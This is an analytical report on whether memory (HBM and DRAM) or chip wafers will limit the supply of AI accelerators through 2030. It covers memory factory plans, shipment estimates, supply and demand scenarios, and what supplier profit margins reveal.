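Memory can go into surplus even while demand grows, if supply grows faster for long enough. The next table is an invented example in which supply grows 25% a year, about the rate SK Hynix expects for 2027, and demand starts 20% above supply.

| Year | Supply | Demand growing 20% a year | Demand growing 15% a year | Demand that falls 10% in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
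| 2026 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2027 | 125 | 144 | 138 | 144 |
| 2028 | 156 | 173 | 159 | 130 |
| 2029 | 195 | 207 | 183 | 156 |

With 20% growth the shortage lasts beyond 2029. With 15% it almost disappears in 2028 and becomes a modest surplus in 2029. A 10% fall in 2028 leaves a sixth of supply without a buyer that year, which is the kind of gap that makes prices collapse. (In the last column demand grows 20% in every year except 2028. In reality the makers would cut production, so the 2029 gap would be smaller.)

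Slower growth in the use of AI can also make chip orders fall. Suppose a cloud company has 100 accelerators and buys another 100 to double its fleet. The next year it expands the fleet by 50%, which again takes 100 accelerators. The year after that it expands by 30% and buys only 90. Its computing power has grown every year, but its orders have fallen by 10% in the last one. The company would also need to replace old chips, which would soften the fall.

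This makes the surplus view more plausible than it first sounds. It requires only that the growth of computing fleets slow from its recent pace while the new memory factories open, not that AI fail.

### When it could happen, and the first signs

In TrendForce's base case, DRAM contract prices start falling in the first quarter of 2028, on the assumption that server shipments will grow more slowly that year, 聯合新聞網 reported. In its pessimistic case, server makers cut orders, companies throughout the supply chain run down their stocks, and neoclouds spend less or merge. Prices for ordinary DRAM would then start falling in the last quarter of 2027, and fall faster in 2028.

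The base case fits the construction schedule. According to DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory-price service, factories that open in 2027 won't add substantial output until 2028. Counterpoint Research, which is still optimistic about memory makers, thinks long-term agreements make a gradual price decline unlikely for at least 18 months from September 2026, or until about March 2028. *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Sigmaintell sees growth through 2028 and a possible pullback in 2029.

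A price fall in 2028 would begin from a very high level. In mid-November TrendForce still expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise in the first half of 2027 and then by 0 to 5% in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounding its four quarterly ranges gives a rise of 8 to 31% over the year. If prices rose 19%, the middle of that range, and then fell 15%, they would return to about their level at the end of 2026, during a shortage.

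Spot prices should fall first. They usually move one to two quarters before contract prices, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Unsold stock is then likely to build up, and customers are likely to ask to delay deliveries or rewrite their contracts.

By late November 2026, flash storage (NAND) had moved closer to surplus than DRAM. The table combines figures from TechRadar's *NAND prices could finally be set to fall*, GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання* and 聯合新聞網. DDR4 is the older standard for ordinary DRAM, and DDR5 is the current one.

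| Sign | Flash storage | Ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Spot prices | Down about 20% since mid-to-late October | DDR4 down about 7% in three weeks; DDR5 up slightly |
| Stocks | High at Chinese cloud companies | Retailers and distributors trying to clear theirs |
| Cloud orders for 2027 | Chinese cuts larger than American increases | American buyers took what Chinese buyers gave up |
| Contract prices | Still rising; TrendForce expects falls from early 2027 | Still rising; TrendForce expects them to level off in late 2027 |

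Flash has six major suppliers, compared with three for most DRAM, and depends more on phones and PCs. Its production lines also do not compete with HBM for wafers, so we can infer little about accelerators from a weak flash market.

The fall in DDR4 prices isn't good evidence of a general surplus either. A one-gigabyte DDR4 chip still cost $43.32, over 40% more per gigabyte than a two-gigabyte DDR5 chip at $60.83. Older memory had become unusually scarce as makers moved to newer products, and part of that premium was bound to disappear. Spot prices for DDR4 and DDR5 had also dipped in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, and the shortage then got worse.

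HBM prices will probably be among the last to react to a surplus. The three makers set them once a year, so they lagged when ordinary DRAM prices rose, according to DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). They would probably also lag when DRAM prices fall. A better early sign of a surplus in memory for accelerators would be makers moving wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM while DRAM prices were falling, because they would have little reason to do that unless HBM orders had weakened even more.

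## Whether announced memory factories match projected demand to 2030

People who expect a memory shortage lasting to 2030 and people who expect a surplus by 2028 mostly base their forecasts on the same factory construction projects. They disagree about how many of the new buildings memory makers will fill with chipmaking equipment and how much memory AI accelerators will need by then.

### What the memory makers plan to build

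Most of the dates below come from Digital Citizen's *Commodity DRAM Supply Could Fall Sharply in 2027 as HBM Demand Expands* (2026). The sums come from TechCentral and from Lee's *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand* (2026). The date for Samsung's P4 line comes from Borecraft's *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch* (2026), the Idaho date from Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, and the Indiana date from IntuitionLabs, a weaker source.

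"Committed" here means the company is already building or equipping the site. "Conditional" means it will add tools only if demand holds up, and "announced" means it has a plan or a budget but little more.

| Supplier | Site | Stated cost | First output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Cheongju, M15X | Over 20 trillion won | Full capacity by the end of 2026 | Committed |
| SK Hynix | Yongin, first factory | Not stated | February 2027 | Building committed, tools conditional |
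| SK Hynix | Yongin, second factory | Not stated | Second half of 2028 | Conditional |
| SK Hynix | Cheongju, M17 | Not stated | No date | Conditional |
| SK Hynix | Indiana | About $4 billion | 2028 or 2029 | Committed |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, new line at P4 | Not stated | First quarter of 2027 | Committed |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, P5 | 60 trillion won | July 2027 or 2028; second part in 2029 | First part committed |
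| Samsung | Yongin | Not stated | 2029 | Announced |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, P6 | Not stated | No date | Unconfirmed |
| Samsung and SK Hynix | South-west Korea | 400 trillion won each | No date | Announced |
| Micron | United States | Over $250 billion to 2035 | Idaho in 2027 at the earliest | Idaho committed, the rest announced |
| Micron | Hiroshima | Not stated | 2028 | Announced |

P5 has two dates because Samsung seems to have changed its plans. In January it expected the factory to start in 2028, but by August it was speeding up construction, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung poised to overtake SK hynix in HBM race* (2026). A July 2027 start would be only 20 months after groundbreaking, so the first output will probably be small. SK Hynix's Indiana plant will package memory, so it won't add DRAM wafers.

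On its October call, SK Hynix said it was building the shells at Yongin and M17 earlier than planned. But it will open the cleanrooms in stages and install tools only as demand requires (권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*). We therefore can't count these buildings as future supply, but they let the company react faster because a finished shell removes much of the two-year wait for a memory factory.

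Tool orders are better evidence of future memory supply than factory buildings. SK Hynix plans to buy about $8 billion of EUV equipment by the end of 2027 (Garg, 2026, *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*). At roughly $340 million a machine, the price implied by Patel's figures, that would buy about 23 machines, or 15% of what ASML expects to be able to build in 2026 and 2027.

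#### South Korea's plan to double capacity

The South Korean government wants to double the country's memory capacity within five years, and the 400 trillion won (about $266 billion) from each company is part of that plan. Doubling in five years takes growth of only 15% a year. That is at the top of the 10 to 15% range that a Taiwanese newspaper, relayed by TrendForce, had already reported for growth in world DRAM capacity. The five years, counted from July 2026, also end in 2031, after this report's 2030 cutoff.

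At its planned 2026 rate of investment, SK Hynix would take about ten years to spend 400 trillion won, and it also has to pay for Yongin and Cheongju. Micron's $250 billion plan runs to 2035, so if it spends the money evenly, about half will come after 2030.

#### CXMT

China's CXMT had 7.7% of world DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to *삼성 ‘연산’ SK ‘패키징’… ‘메모리 장벽’ 넘는다* (민, 2026). It faces restrictions on buying advanced tools, so its expansion is harder to predict than the other memory makers'.

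CXMT can help accelerator makers indirectly, by selling more memory to phone and PC makers so that its competitors can move DRAM production to HBM. TechCentral mentioned reports in July that Apple was considering Chinese chip suppliers. If CXMT doubled its output and sold the extra memory this way, it could free about 25 billion gigabits of its competitors' DRAM output, assuming that world output is about 320 billion gigabits and that CXMT's share of output equals its share of revenue. At a trade ratio of 4 gigabits of DRAM to 1 of HBM, competitors could use that capacity to make about 6 billion gigabits of HBM, around a sixth of what the industry is likely to ship in 2026.

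### How much HBM they will ship

Digital Citizen and MegaObzor, which credits Business Times, both report that Samsung will ship 12 billion gigabytes of HBM in 2026 and 20 billion in 2027, and that SK Hynix will ship 18 billion and 24 billion. The numbers are plausible, but the unit should be gigabits, which are one-eighth the size.

Korean sources give nearly the same numbers in gigabits. Lee reported that KB Securities expected 11.2 billion gigabits from Samsung in 2026. ZDNet Korea's *삼성·SK HBM, 올해도 잘 팔린다...양사 도합 300억Gb 달할 듯* (2026) estimated about 11 billion for Samsung and 20 billion for SK Hynix. The numbers also cannot be in gigabytes, because the two companies would then ship 44 billion gigabytes of HBM alone in 2027, more than the newspaper figure above of 40 billion gigabytes for all the world's DRAM in 2026.

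The world total also includes Micron, which Counterpoint expects to ship 20% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 21% in 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*. That would leave Samsung and SK Hynix with about 79% in both years, so the world total would be 38 billion gigabits in 2026 (30 / 0.79) and 56 billion in 2027 (44 / 0.79), an increase of 47%.

The total for 2027 is less certain. The shipment forecasts put SK Hynix ahead of Samsung that year, while UBS and Counterpoint expect Samsung to be slightly ahead. The estimated total is 50 billion when scaled up from Samsung's 20 billion alone, and 62 billion when scaled up from SK Hynix's 24 billion alone.

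Samsung's forecast also depends on getting more memory out of each wafer. The company is expected to start processing about 250,000 HBM wafers a month in 2027, up from 180,000, according to *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* (卜, 2026). That is 39% more wafers for 67% more memory, so each wafer would have to produce 20% more memory. Better yields and a denser process might achieve this. But the Russian outlet CNews reported that in October a Samsung executive said the larger dies of HBM4E, the next version, would limit supply. If output per wafer doesn't improve, Samsung will ship about 17 billion gigabits.

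SK Hynix's figure for 2026 has probably fallen since March, when ZDNet Korea put it at 20 billion. By June, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) was reporting that SK Hynix had run into delays with HBM4 and moved capacity to ordinary DRAM.

### Supply and demand in 2026 and 2027

A B300 or Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM. The 2026 HBM supply is therefore enough for about 16 million such GPUs, and the 2027 supply for about 24 million, before packaging losses.

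The table compares this supply with several measures of demand, in billions of gigabits.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM supply | 38 | 56 |
| Demand implied by Chiam and colleagues | 35 | No figure |
| DIGITIMES's 26 million accelerators, at 288 gigabytes each | No figure | 60 |
| Nvidia doubles its chip sales and other buyers stand still | No figure | 64 |
| Customers everywhere ask for twice the supply | No figure | 112 |

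The March figures from Chiam and colleagues show a small HBM surplus in 2026. They said that 27.7 billion gigabits was nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, so total demand would be about 35 billion gigabits. But their model probably counts only the HBM that chip designers could use with the wafers they expected to get, so the surplus doesn't show that buyers had all the memory they wanted.

The Nvidia row uses Jensen Huang's statement that the company's chip sales will double in 2027, reported in *젠슨 황 "엔비디아, 내년 칩 판매 2배" 전망에…삼전·닉스, '차세대 HBM 전환' 빨라지나* (이, 2026). It assumes that Nvidia takes 69% of HBM in 2026, the share Epoch AI estimated for 2025, and that memory per chip stays the same. If Huang is right, the true shortage would be larger, because other buyers will also want more HBM.

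The last row applies SK Hynix's October statement about its own customers to the whole industry. It is the least reliable row because it probably counts some requests twice.

DIGITIMES's forecast implies a shortage of about 7%, which is too small to support a firm conclusion. The shortage would disappear if accelerators averaged 269 gigabytes of memory each. DIGITIMES also forecasts shipments rather than demand, so it may have already lowered its forecast to allow for scarce memory.

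#### A check against N3 wafers

The 1.7 million N3 wafers estimated earlier for AI chips in 2027 would make about 10 million Rubin GPUs, at six per wafer. Those GPUs would use only 24 billion gigabits of HBM. To use the rest of that year's HBM supply, buyers would need about 14 million B300s, which are made on an older process.

That would make wafers a much tighter limit than memory in 2027, which would be strange because Samsung has already allocated all its HBM4 for that year, according to CNews. The assumption of six GPUs per wafer may be too low. At twelve per wafer, N3 accelerators would use 47 billion gigabits, and chips on older processes could easily use the remaining 9 billion. A wafer also yields more chips when the accelerators are smaller, as with Google's TPU v7.

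### Memory per accelerator

Chiam and colleagues expected a Rubin Ultra to carry four times as much memory as a Rubin, or roughly 1,150 gigabytes. The 2027 memory supply would then fill only 6 million Rubin Ultras, compared with 24 million Rubins. Nvidia's original design gave the Rubin Ultra four compute dies, while Rubin has two. Six million Rubin Ultras would therefore have as much logic as 12 million Rubins but need twice as much memory.

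| Package | Memory | Packages from 56 billion gigabits | The same in Rubins' worth of logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 288 GB | 24 million | 24 million |
| Rubin Ultra with four times the memory | 1,152 GB | 6 million | 12 million |
| Rubin Ultra with twice the memory | 576 GB | 12 million | 24 million |

Nvidia may not ship the version with four times the memory. In October SK Hynix confirmed that some customers were moving from twelve-die to eight-die stacks so they could build more accelerators from a limited supply of HBM. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, relays media reports that Nvidia is one of these customers.

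Using eight dies instead of twelve would cut a stack's capacity by a third if the dies stayed the same. But customers are also moving from HBM4 to HBM4E, whose dies hold more. If each die holds a third more, the stack loses only 11% of its capacity. In either case, buyers can reduce the memory in each accelerator within a product generation, much faster than anyone can build a factory.

### Low, middle and high cases for 2030

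The next estimate starts from 2027, with 56 billion gigabits of HBM, 30% of DRAM wafers going to HBM, and 26 million accelerators. It treats every accelerator as having as much logic as a Rubin. In billions of gigabits,

supply in 2030 = 56 × (1 + capacity growth)³ × HBM's share of wafers / 30%

demand in 2030 = 26 × (1 + accelerator growth)³ × gigabytes per accelerator × 8 / 1,000

The starting share comes from a Samsung executive's forecast that HBM would take nearly 30% of the industry's DRAM wafers in 2027, according to CNA's *Samsung Electronics says HBM to account for nearly 30% of industry DRAM*. Capacity growth is measured in bits, so it includes denser processes as well as new factories. The low and middle growth rates come from the 10 to 15% that TrendForce relayed, and the high rate is about what SK Hynix expects for the DRAM market in 2027.

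The high rate for accelerators, 40% a year, is SK Hynix's forecast for growth in spending on AI data centres to 2030. Some forecasts are higher. 민 reported that Counterpoint expects HBM demand for custom accelerators such as Google's to grow 35-fold from 2024 to 2028, which is 2.4-fold a year from a small base. The other values are assumptions.

With all four assumptions at their middle values, supply is 114 billion gigabits and demand is about 175 billion, so memory makers could meet 65% of demand. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

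| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Demand met at the low value | Demand met at the high value | Value that balances the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM capacity growth a year | 10% | 15% | 25% | 57% | 83% | 33% |
| HBM's share of wafers in 2030 | 30% | 40% | 50% | 49% | 81% | 62% |
| Memory per accelerator | 288 GB | 432 GB | 576 GB | 97% | 49% | 280 GB |
| Growth in accelerators a year | 10% | 25% | 40% | 95% | 46% | 8% |

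No single change within these ranges produces a surplus, but changing either demand assumption alone comes very close. If memory per accelerator stays at 288 gigabytes and the number of accelerators grows by 10% a year, supply exceeds demand by 42%, or by 25% with the slowest capacity growth. If only the supply assumptions change, the fastest capacity growth and a 50% share for HBM together produce a surplus of just 4%.

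So the disagreement about 2030 is mainly about demand. Even if the makers build every factory in the first table at a normal pace, there could be either a glut or a shortage.

The middle case probably exaggerates the shortage, because many of the 26 million accelerators are smaller than a Rubin. If demand in 2027 were 50 billion gigabits instead of 60 billion, the makers could meet 78% of demand in 2030. The calculation could also understate the shortage, because it assumes that HBM gains as much from denser processes as ordinary DRAM does, and larger HBM dies could cancel some of that gain.

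#### What a larger share for HBM would cost

If HBM's share of wafers rose to 40%, ordinary DRAM output would grow by about 9% a year from 2027 to 2030. At 50%, it would grow by only 3%. MegaObzor cites a forecast that demand for ordinary DRAM will grow by 22% a year in 2027 and 2028. Part of the extra HBM for accelerator buyers would then come from wafers needed for server memory, leaving server memory in short supply.

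Some warnings about the supply of ordinary DRAM are exaggerated. Digital Citizen reported that the head of Apacer, a Taiwanese memory module company, said manufacturers might release only 30% as much ordinary DRAM in 2027 as in 2026. But if total wafers grow by 12% and HBM's share of them rises from 20% to 30%, the wafers left for ordinary DRAM fall by only 2%. He may have meant the chips available to companies like his after the largest customers have taken theirs.

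### Are there enough factories?

MegaObzor reports a Chosun Biz estimate that the industry will have capacity for 1.955 million DRAM wafers in 2026. This must be a monthly figure, since Samsung's HBM alone takes more than two million wafers a year. Growth of 12% would bring capacity to about 2.2 million wafers a month in 2027.

Borecraft puts Samsung's new P4 line at 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month. In the middle case, capacity has to grow by 15% a year after 2027. If denser processes provide about half of that growth, the industry has to add roughly 490,000 wafers a month by 2030, or four to five lines the size of P4's. If denser processes provide none of it, the industry has to add about ten such lines.

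The first table has seven DRAM factories or extensions with dates between 2027 and 2029, not counting P4. They should be enough for 15% growth if the makers equip them. They are very unlikely to provide the 33% growth a year that would balance the market in the middle case. Growth that fast would take about 18 lines in three years, even with the same help from denser processes, and a factory that opens in 2029 won't be full by 2030.

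Long-term contracts have made memory makers more likely to equip the earlier factories. Samsung's contracts cover 60 to 70% of its capacity, according to CNews, and SK Hynix has similar agreements. It is less certain that makers will equip the later factories, because they will have to order many of the tools in 2028 to affect supply in 2030, and TrendForce's base case has DRAM prices starting to fall at the beginning of 2028.

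## What prices and profit margins show about the limit

The announced factories could produce either a glut or a shortage by 2030. Current profit margins offer another clue to the limit, though the scarcest input may not always earn the highest margin. Micron (2026) reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 84.6% in the quarter to 28 May. TSMC's was 66.4% in the third quarter, according to Market Business News. Judged by margins alone, memory would be the limit on AI chips.

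These margins are good evidence that DRAM is scarce, but much weaker evidence that memory, rather than N3 wafers, limits how many accelerators the industry can make. TSMC may be charging far less than its wafers are worth, and demand unrelated to accelerators also raises DRAM prices.

### One more stack or one more wafer

The shadow price of an input is the value that one more unit of it would add. If the input has slack, its shadow price is zero, because the extra unit would go unused.

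Suppose a finished Rubin GPU is worth $40,000 more to its buyer than its parts cost to make (an invented figure). Each GPU needs eight HBM stacks, and estimates by Chiam and colleagues imply about six GPUs per N3 wafer.

| What is scarce | Value of one extra HBM stack | Value of one extra N3 wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | $5,000 | $0 |
| N3 wafers | $0 | $240,000 |
| Both, in exact balance | $0 on its own | $0 on its own, $240,000 with 48 extra stacks |

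If everything else has slack, the two shadow prices have to satisfy

8*s* + *w*/6 = $40,000

where *s* is the shadow price of a stack and *w* that of a wafer. When memory is the limit, *w* is zero and *s* is $5,000. When wafers are the limit, *s* is zero and *w* is $240,000. In an exact tie, many combinations fit, such as $2,500 for a stack and $120,000 for a wafer, and the actual prices depend on who bargains better.

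A supplier earns this value only if it charges for it. Epoch AI puts the price of an N3 wafer at about $20,000. At TSMC's overall gross margin, about $13,000 of that is gross profit. If wafers were the limit in the example, TSMC would collect less than 6% of the $240,000 an extra wafer was worth. Nvidia would keep the rest, or pass some of it on to cloud companies and AI labs. The highest margins would then be at companies that don't make the scarce part.

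### Where the money for components went

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. Its share of component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

About $8 billion of that $20 billion increase came from the four companies buying a larger share of the world's HBM, which rose from 66% to 90% in 2025. The rest came from a combination of higher prices and larger quantities, and only higher prices would be a sign of scarcity.

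A component's share of the cost is a poor guide to which component limits supply. HBM was about half the cost in early 2024, but packaging was the tightest constraint at the end of that year. The EUV lithography machines needed for a gigawatt of chips cost about 2% as much as that gigawatt, yet Patel expects them to become the limit.

### Who earned what in 2026

The table gives the latest results as of late November. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, research and overheads. Micron's figures come from Mynavi News' *Micronの超絶決算が継続中* (2026) and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Micron posts record earnings, signals upside for Samsung, SK hynix* (2026). The SK Hynix and Samsung margins are calculated from profits and revenue given by Ganglani and by Mathur (2026), in *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns*. The other figures come from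 Tom's Hardware for Nvidia, Market Business News for TSMC, and ASML (2026).

| Company | Quarter | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | To 3 September | 86.8% gross, 80.7% operating |
| SK Hynix | July to September | 80% operating |
| Samsung's chip division | July to September | 72% operating |
| Nvidia | To 25 October | 74.8% gross |
| TSMC | July to September | 66.4% gross |
| ASML | July to September | 57.5% gross |

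Samsung's figure covers its whole chip business, including the chips it makes for other companies, so its margin on memory alone may be different.

Micron's accounts show that most of its revenue growth came from higher prices. Between the quarters ending in May 2025 and May 2026, its revenue rose from $9.3 billion to $41.5 billion, while its production costs rose only from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion. At the earlier quarter's margin of 37.7%, costs of $6.4 billion would imply revenue of about $10.3 billion. The remaining $31 billion is a rough estimate of Micron's scarcity rent for the later quarter. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because memory gets cheaper to make over time and Micron may have shipped more than its costs suggest.

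Some of the memory makers' extra profit comes from Nvidia. Kress complained of "extreme pricing conditions" in memory in August, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'* (2026). She expected Nvidia's gross margin to fall from 75% to a low of 71 to 72%. In November, she repeated that forecast for the quarter then under way. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that she expects a margin of 72 to 73% in the next fiscal year, when Nvidia's own price increases should help.

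Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion for the quarter. At that revenue, a fall in its gross margin from 74.8% to 71.5% would reduce its gross profit by about $4.3 billion, to about $93 billion. Memory makers have therefore taken only a small part of what Nvidia earns on its chips.

### When ordinary DRAM became more profitable than HBM

HBM used to have clearly higher margins than ordinary DRAM, which gave memory makers a reason to use more of their wafers for it. Chiam and colleagues reported that by March 2026, margins on ordinary DRAM had matched or exceeded those on contracted HBM.

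Micron's results fit this account. Its Cloud Memory unit includes HBM, its Core Data Center unit sells to other server customers, and its Mobile and Client unit sells memory for phones and PCs. The table shows their operating margins. The last column comes from Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

| Unit | Quarter to May 2025 | To February 2026 | To May 2026 | To September 2026 |
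|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Memory | 46% | 66% | 78% | 76% |
| Core Data Center | 20% | 67% | 83% | 85% |
| Mobile and Client | 15% | 76% | 86% | 88% |

The comparison is imperfect because Cloud Memory also sells ordinary DRAM and the other units also sell flash, but the change was large and quick. In the quarter to August 2025, Cloud Memory still had a gross margin of 59%, compared with 44.7% for the whole company, according to Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025).

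#### Why this points to wafers

If stacking were the main shortage, memory makers would have wafers they couldn't turn into HBM. They would sell those as ordinary DRAM, which doesn't need the stacking lines, so ordinary DRAM would be fairly cheap while HBM would be very expensive. High margins on ordinary DRAM therefore mean that wafers are scarce.

Micron's spending plans also suggest this. Mehrotra said the company was raising its budget because it needed DRAM cleanroom space, and that most of the increase would go to construction (Asianet Newsable, *MU Stock Drops After Hours*, 2026).

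Stacking capacity could also be scarce, because HBM prices set in 2025 contracts may not reflect a shortage that developed later. The prices agreed for 2027 will be a better test. If HBM earns much more per wafer than ordinary DRAM at those prices, even after the cost of stacking, something specific to HBM is also scarce.

#### What it did to the incentive to make HBM

A memory maker with a limited number of wafers wants the most profit from each one. Suppose a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields 2,000 gigabytes, and contracts fix the price of HBM at $15 a gigabyte. Both figures are invented, and the table leaves out production costs.

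| Price of ordinary DRAM per gigabyte | Revenue from an ordinary wafer | From an HBM wafer at a trade ratio of 3 to 1 | From an HBM wafer at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $6,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| $4.50 | $9,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| $6.00 | $12,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 |

When ordinary DRAM sells for $4.50 a gigabyte, HBM brings in more revenue than DRAM at the old ratio of 3 to 1 but less at the new ratio of 4 to 1. The move to HBM4 can therefore remove the incentive to make HBM even if DRAM prices don't change. When DRAM sells for $6, HBM buyers would have to pay $18 a gigabyte at 3 to 1, or $24 at 4 to 1, to match the revenue from DRAM, and more still to cover the cost of stacking.

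Percentage margins make the reversal look stronger than it is. Suppose an ordinary wafer costs $3,000 to process and an HBM wafer costs $4,500, including stacking. At an 80% margin on both, the maker makes a profit of $12,000 on the ordinary wafer and $18,000 on the HBM wafer, so it should still choose HBM.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Micron's margins had moved too far apart by September. They were 76% for HBM and 88% for ordinary DRAM, so an HBM wafer would have to cost 2.3 times as much to make as an ordinary one to earn the same profit. At the May margins for the same two units, the ratio was only 1.7.

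Memory makers nevertheless kept making HBM. Samsung's revenue from HBM4 more than tripled in the third quarter compared with the second, according to Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Q3 Operating Profit Soars 783% As AI Boom Drives Record Earnings* (2026). Some of this growth came from replacing older HBM, since HBM4 was still only 60% of Samsung's HBM business, as Toyo Keizai's *サムスン電子が4四半期連続で過去最高益* (2026) reported. At Micron, the phone and PC unit had the highest margin of any unit but was the only one to ship less memory than in the previous quarter.

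The companies don't simply move wafers to whichever product earns most that quarter. They have contracts to fulfil, and probably don't want to lose their largest AI customers just before a new round of price talks. Samsung is also seeking more long-term contracts, according to Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* (2026). Leaving Nvidia short of memory would not help it get them. Short-term profit probably still had some influence. SK Hynix moved some capacity from HBM to ordinary DRAM in 2026, after delays with HBM4.

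If HBM buyers agree to pay more in 2027, makers will have a reason to move wafers back to HBM, which would make ordinary DRAM even scarcer.

### High margins on something that isn't the limit

Memory can be expensive for AI companies without limiting how many accelerators they get. If server and PC makers bid up the price of ordinary DRAM, HBM buyers have to pay more for each DRAM wafer. They can still get more memory if they match those bids and memory makers have room on their stacking lines. Meanwhile, the supply of N3 wafers could limit how many accelerators they can build.

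AI companies can afford to pay a lot more for DRAM. By Patel's figures, an extra $10,000 for each of the 170,000 DRAM wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips would add $1.7 billion, or 3.4%, to the total cost.

Suppliers can also earn high margins because they have few competitors. The three large DRAM makers could in principle raise prices by keeping finished chips off the market, but Micron's accounts show no sign of this. Its inventory equalled about 122 days of production costs in both August 2025 and May 2026, and would probably have grown if Micron had been withholding memory on a large scale.

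IDC thinks memory makers are deliberately limiting supply. If they are doing this by holding back on new factories, buyers still face a real shortage, but the makers could relieve it by building more.

Nvidia's 74.8% margin is even harder to interpret. Nvidia designs chips and doesn't make wafers or memory, so its margin partly reflects how much customers prefer its hardware and software. The margin also reflects the scarce supplies that Nvidia reserved early. Patel says the chip companies "hold all the cards because they've secured the capacity". We can't tell from the margin how much customer preference and reserved supply each contribute.

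### A real limit without high margins

Margins can take a long time to respond to a shortage. For most of 2025, HBM was probably the tightest constraint on accelerators, but Micron's gross margin was only 44.7% in the quarter to August. It reached 86.8% a year later, when analysts no longer agreed on whether memory was the limit. Most of the increase came as the shortage spread to ordinary DRAM, whose prices change faster than those in annual HBM contracts.

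TSMC's margin may never clearly show the shortage of its wafers. It fell from 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026 to 66.4% in the third, mainly because of the cost of starting 2-nanometre production, yet Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. Patel said in early 2026 that TSMC was not raising prices, while he expected memory makers to double or triple theirs again.

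TSMC could charge more. Doubling the price of an N3 wafer from $20,000 would raise the cost of a gigawatt by $1.1 billion, or about 2%. Instead, TSMC allocates wafers partly by how early and how firmly customers commit. Patel says Nvidia placed non-cancellable orders well before Google or Amazon did, which helps explain why TSMC had so little left for Google. TSMC probably holds back on price because it wants to keep its customers for decades, and very high prices would encourage them to try Samsung or Intel.

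ASML has the lowest margin in the table, although it is the only maker of EUV machines and expects to fall short of demand. Its gross margin rose from 54.0% in the second quarter to 57.5% in the third, but ASML attributes its better-than-expected result to sales of productivity upgrades for existing machines.

Patel is probably right that ASML could charge much more for its EUV machines. Tom's Hardware reported that ASML sold 17 of them for $4.59 billion in the third quarter, or about $270 million each, which is less than the $300 million to $400 million Patel gives as the current range. He calls ASML one of the most generous companies in the world and says it has never raised prices by more than it improved its machines, but his numbers don't quite prove this. He says the price of an EUV machine will have risen 2.7-fold by 2028, from $150 million to $400 million, and that its capabilities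 have "more than doubled".

If N3 wafers or EUV machines become the limit in 2028, we should not expect TSMC's or ASML's margins to show it first.

### Which indicators to check first

The most useful indicators come first in this list, and each can mislead in its own way.

1. Unused parts: a growing stock of unpackaged logic dies suggests that packaging or memory is the limit. Companies also build up stock before launching a product.
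2. Refused orders: if a supplier turns down a customer willing to pay more, the input is scarce even if its price is stable. The size of the refused order can exaggerate the shortage.
3. Purchase commitments: Nvidia's more than tripled in the six months to late October 2026, and most of the latest increase was for memory. This shows what Nvidia expects to be scarce, which may not be what limits it now.
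4. New HBM contract prices: if an HBM wafer earns much more than an ordinary DRAM wafer after stacking costs, stacking or another HBM-specific step is probably scarce. Prices from last year's contracts can hide this.
5. A sudden rise in a supplier's margin: if production costs are steady, prices have probably risen because of a shortage. The shortage may be in products that accelerators don't use.
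6. The level of a supplier's margin: a high one may come from weak competition, and a low one may come from a decision not to raise prices.
7. A part's share of component costs: it can rise simply because each accelerator contains more of that part.

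## How earlier forecasts of the bottleneck turned out

Since at least 2023, people have been forecasting what will limit the supply of AI chips. Of the twelve forecasts in the table below, three came true, eight were wrong, and one can't be scored until 2030. In seven of the eight that were wrong, the forecaster underestimated the AI boom.

TSMC made six of the twelve forecasts. Three come from its *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), and TSMC (2024) made two more a year later. It made the sixth in early 2025, and an analyst quoted it on the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). Of the other six, two come from the July 2023 article by Patel and colleagues, two from Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, and one each from the bank Morgan Stanley and the trade publisher DIGITIMES.

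The scores follow these rules:

- Right: it happened by the date given, or an amount came within 20% of the forecast.
- Early: it happened after the date given, or only partly.
- Late: it happened well before the date given, or was clearly going to. This includes amounts that the world reached ahead of time.
- Wrong: the opposite happened.

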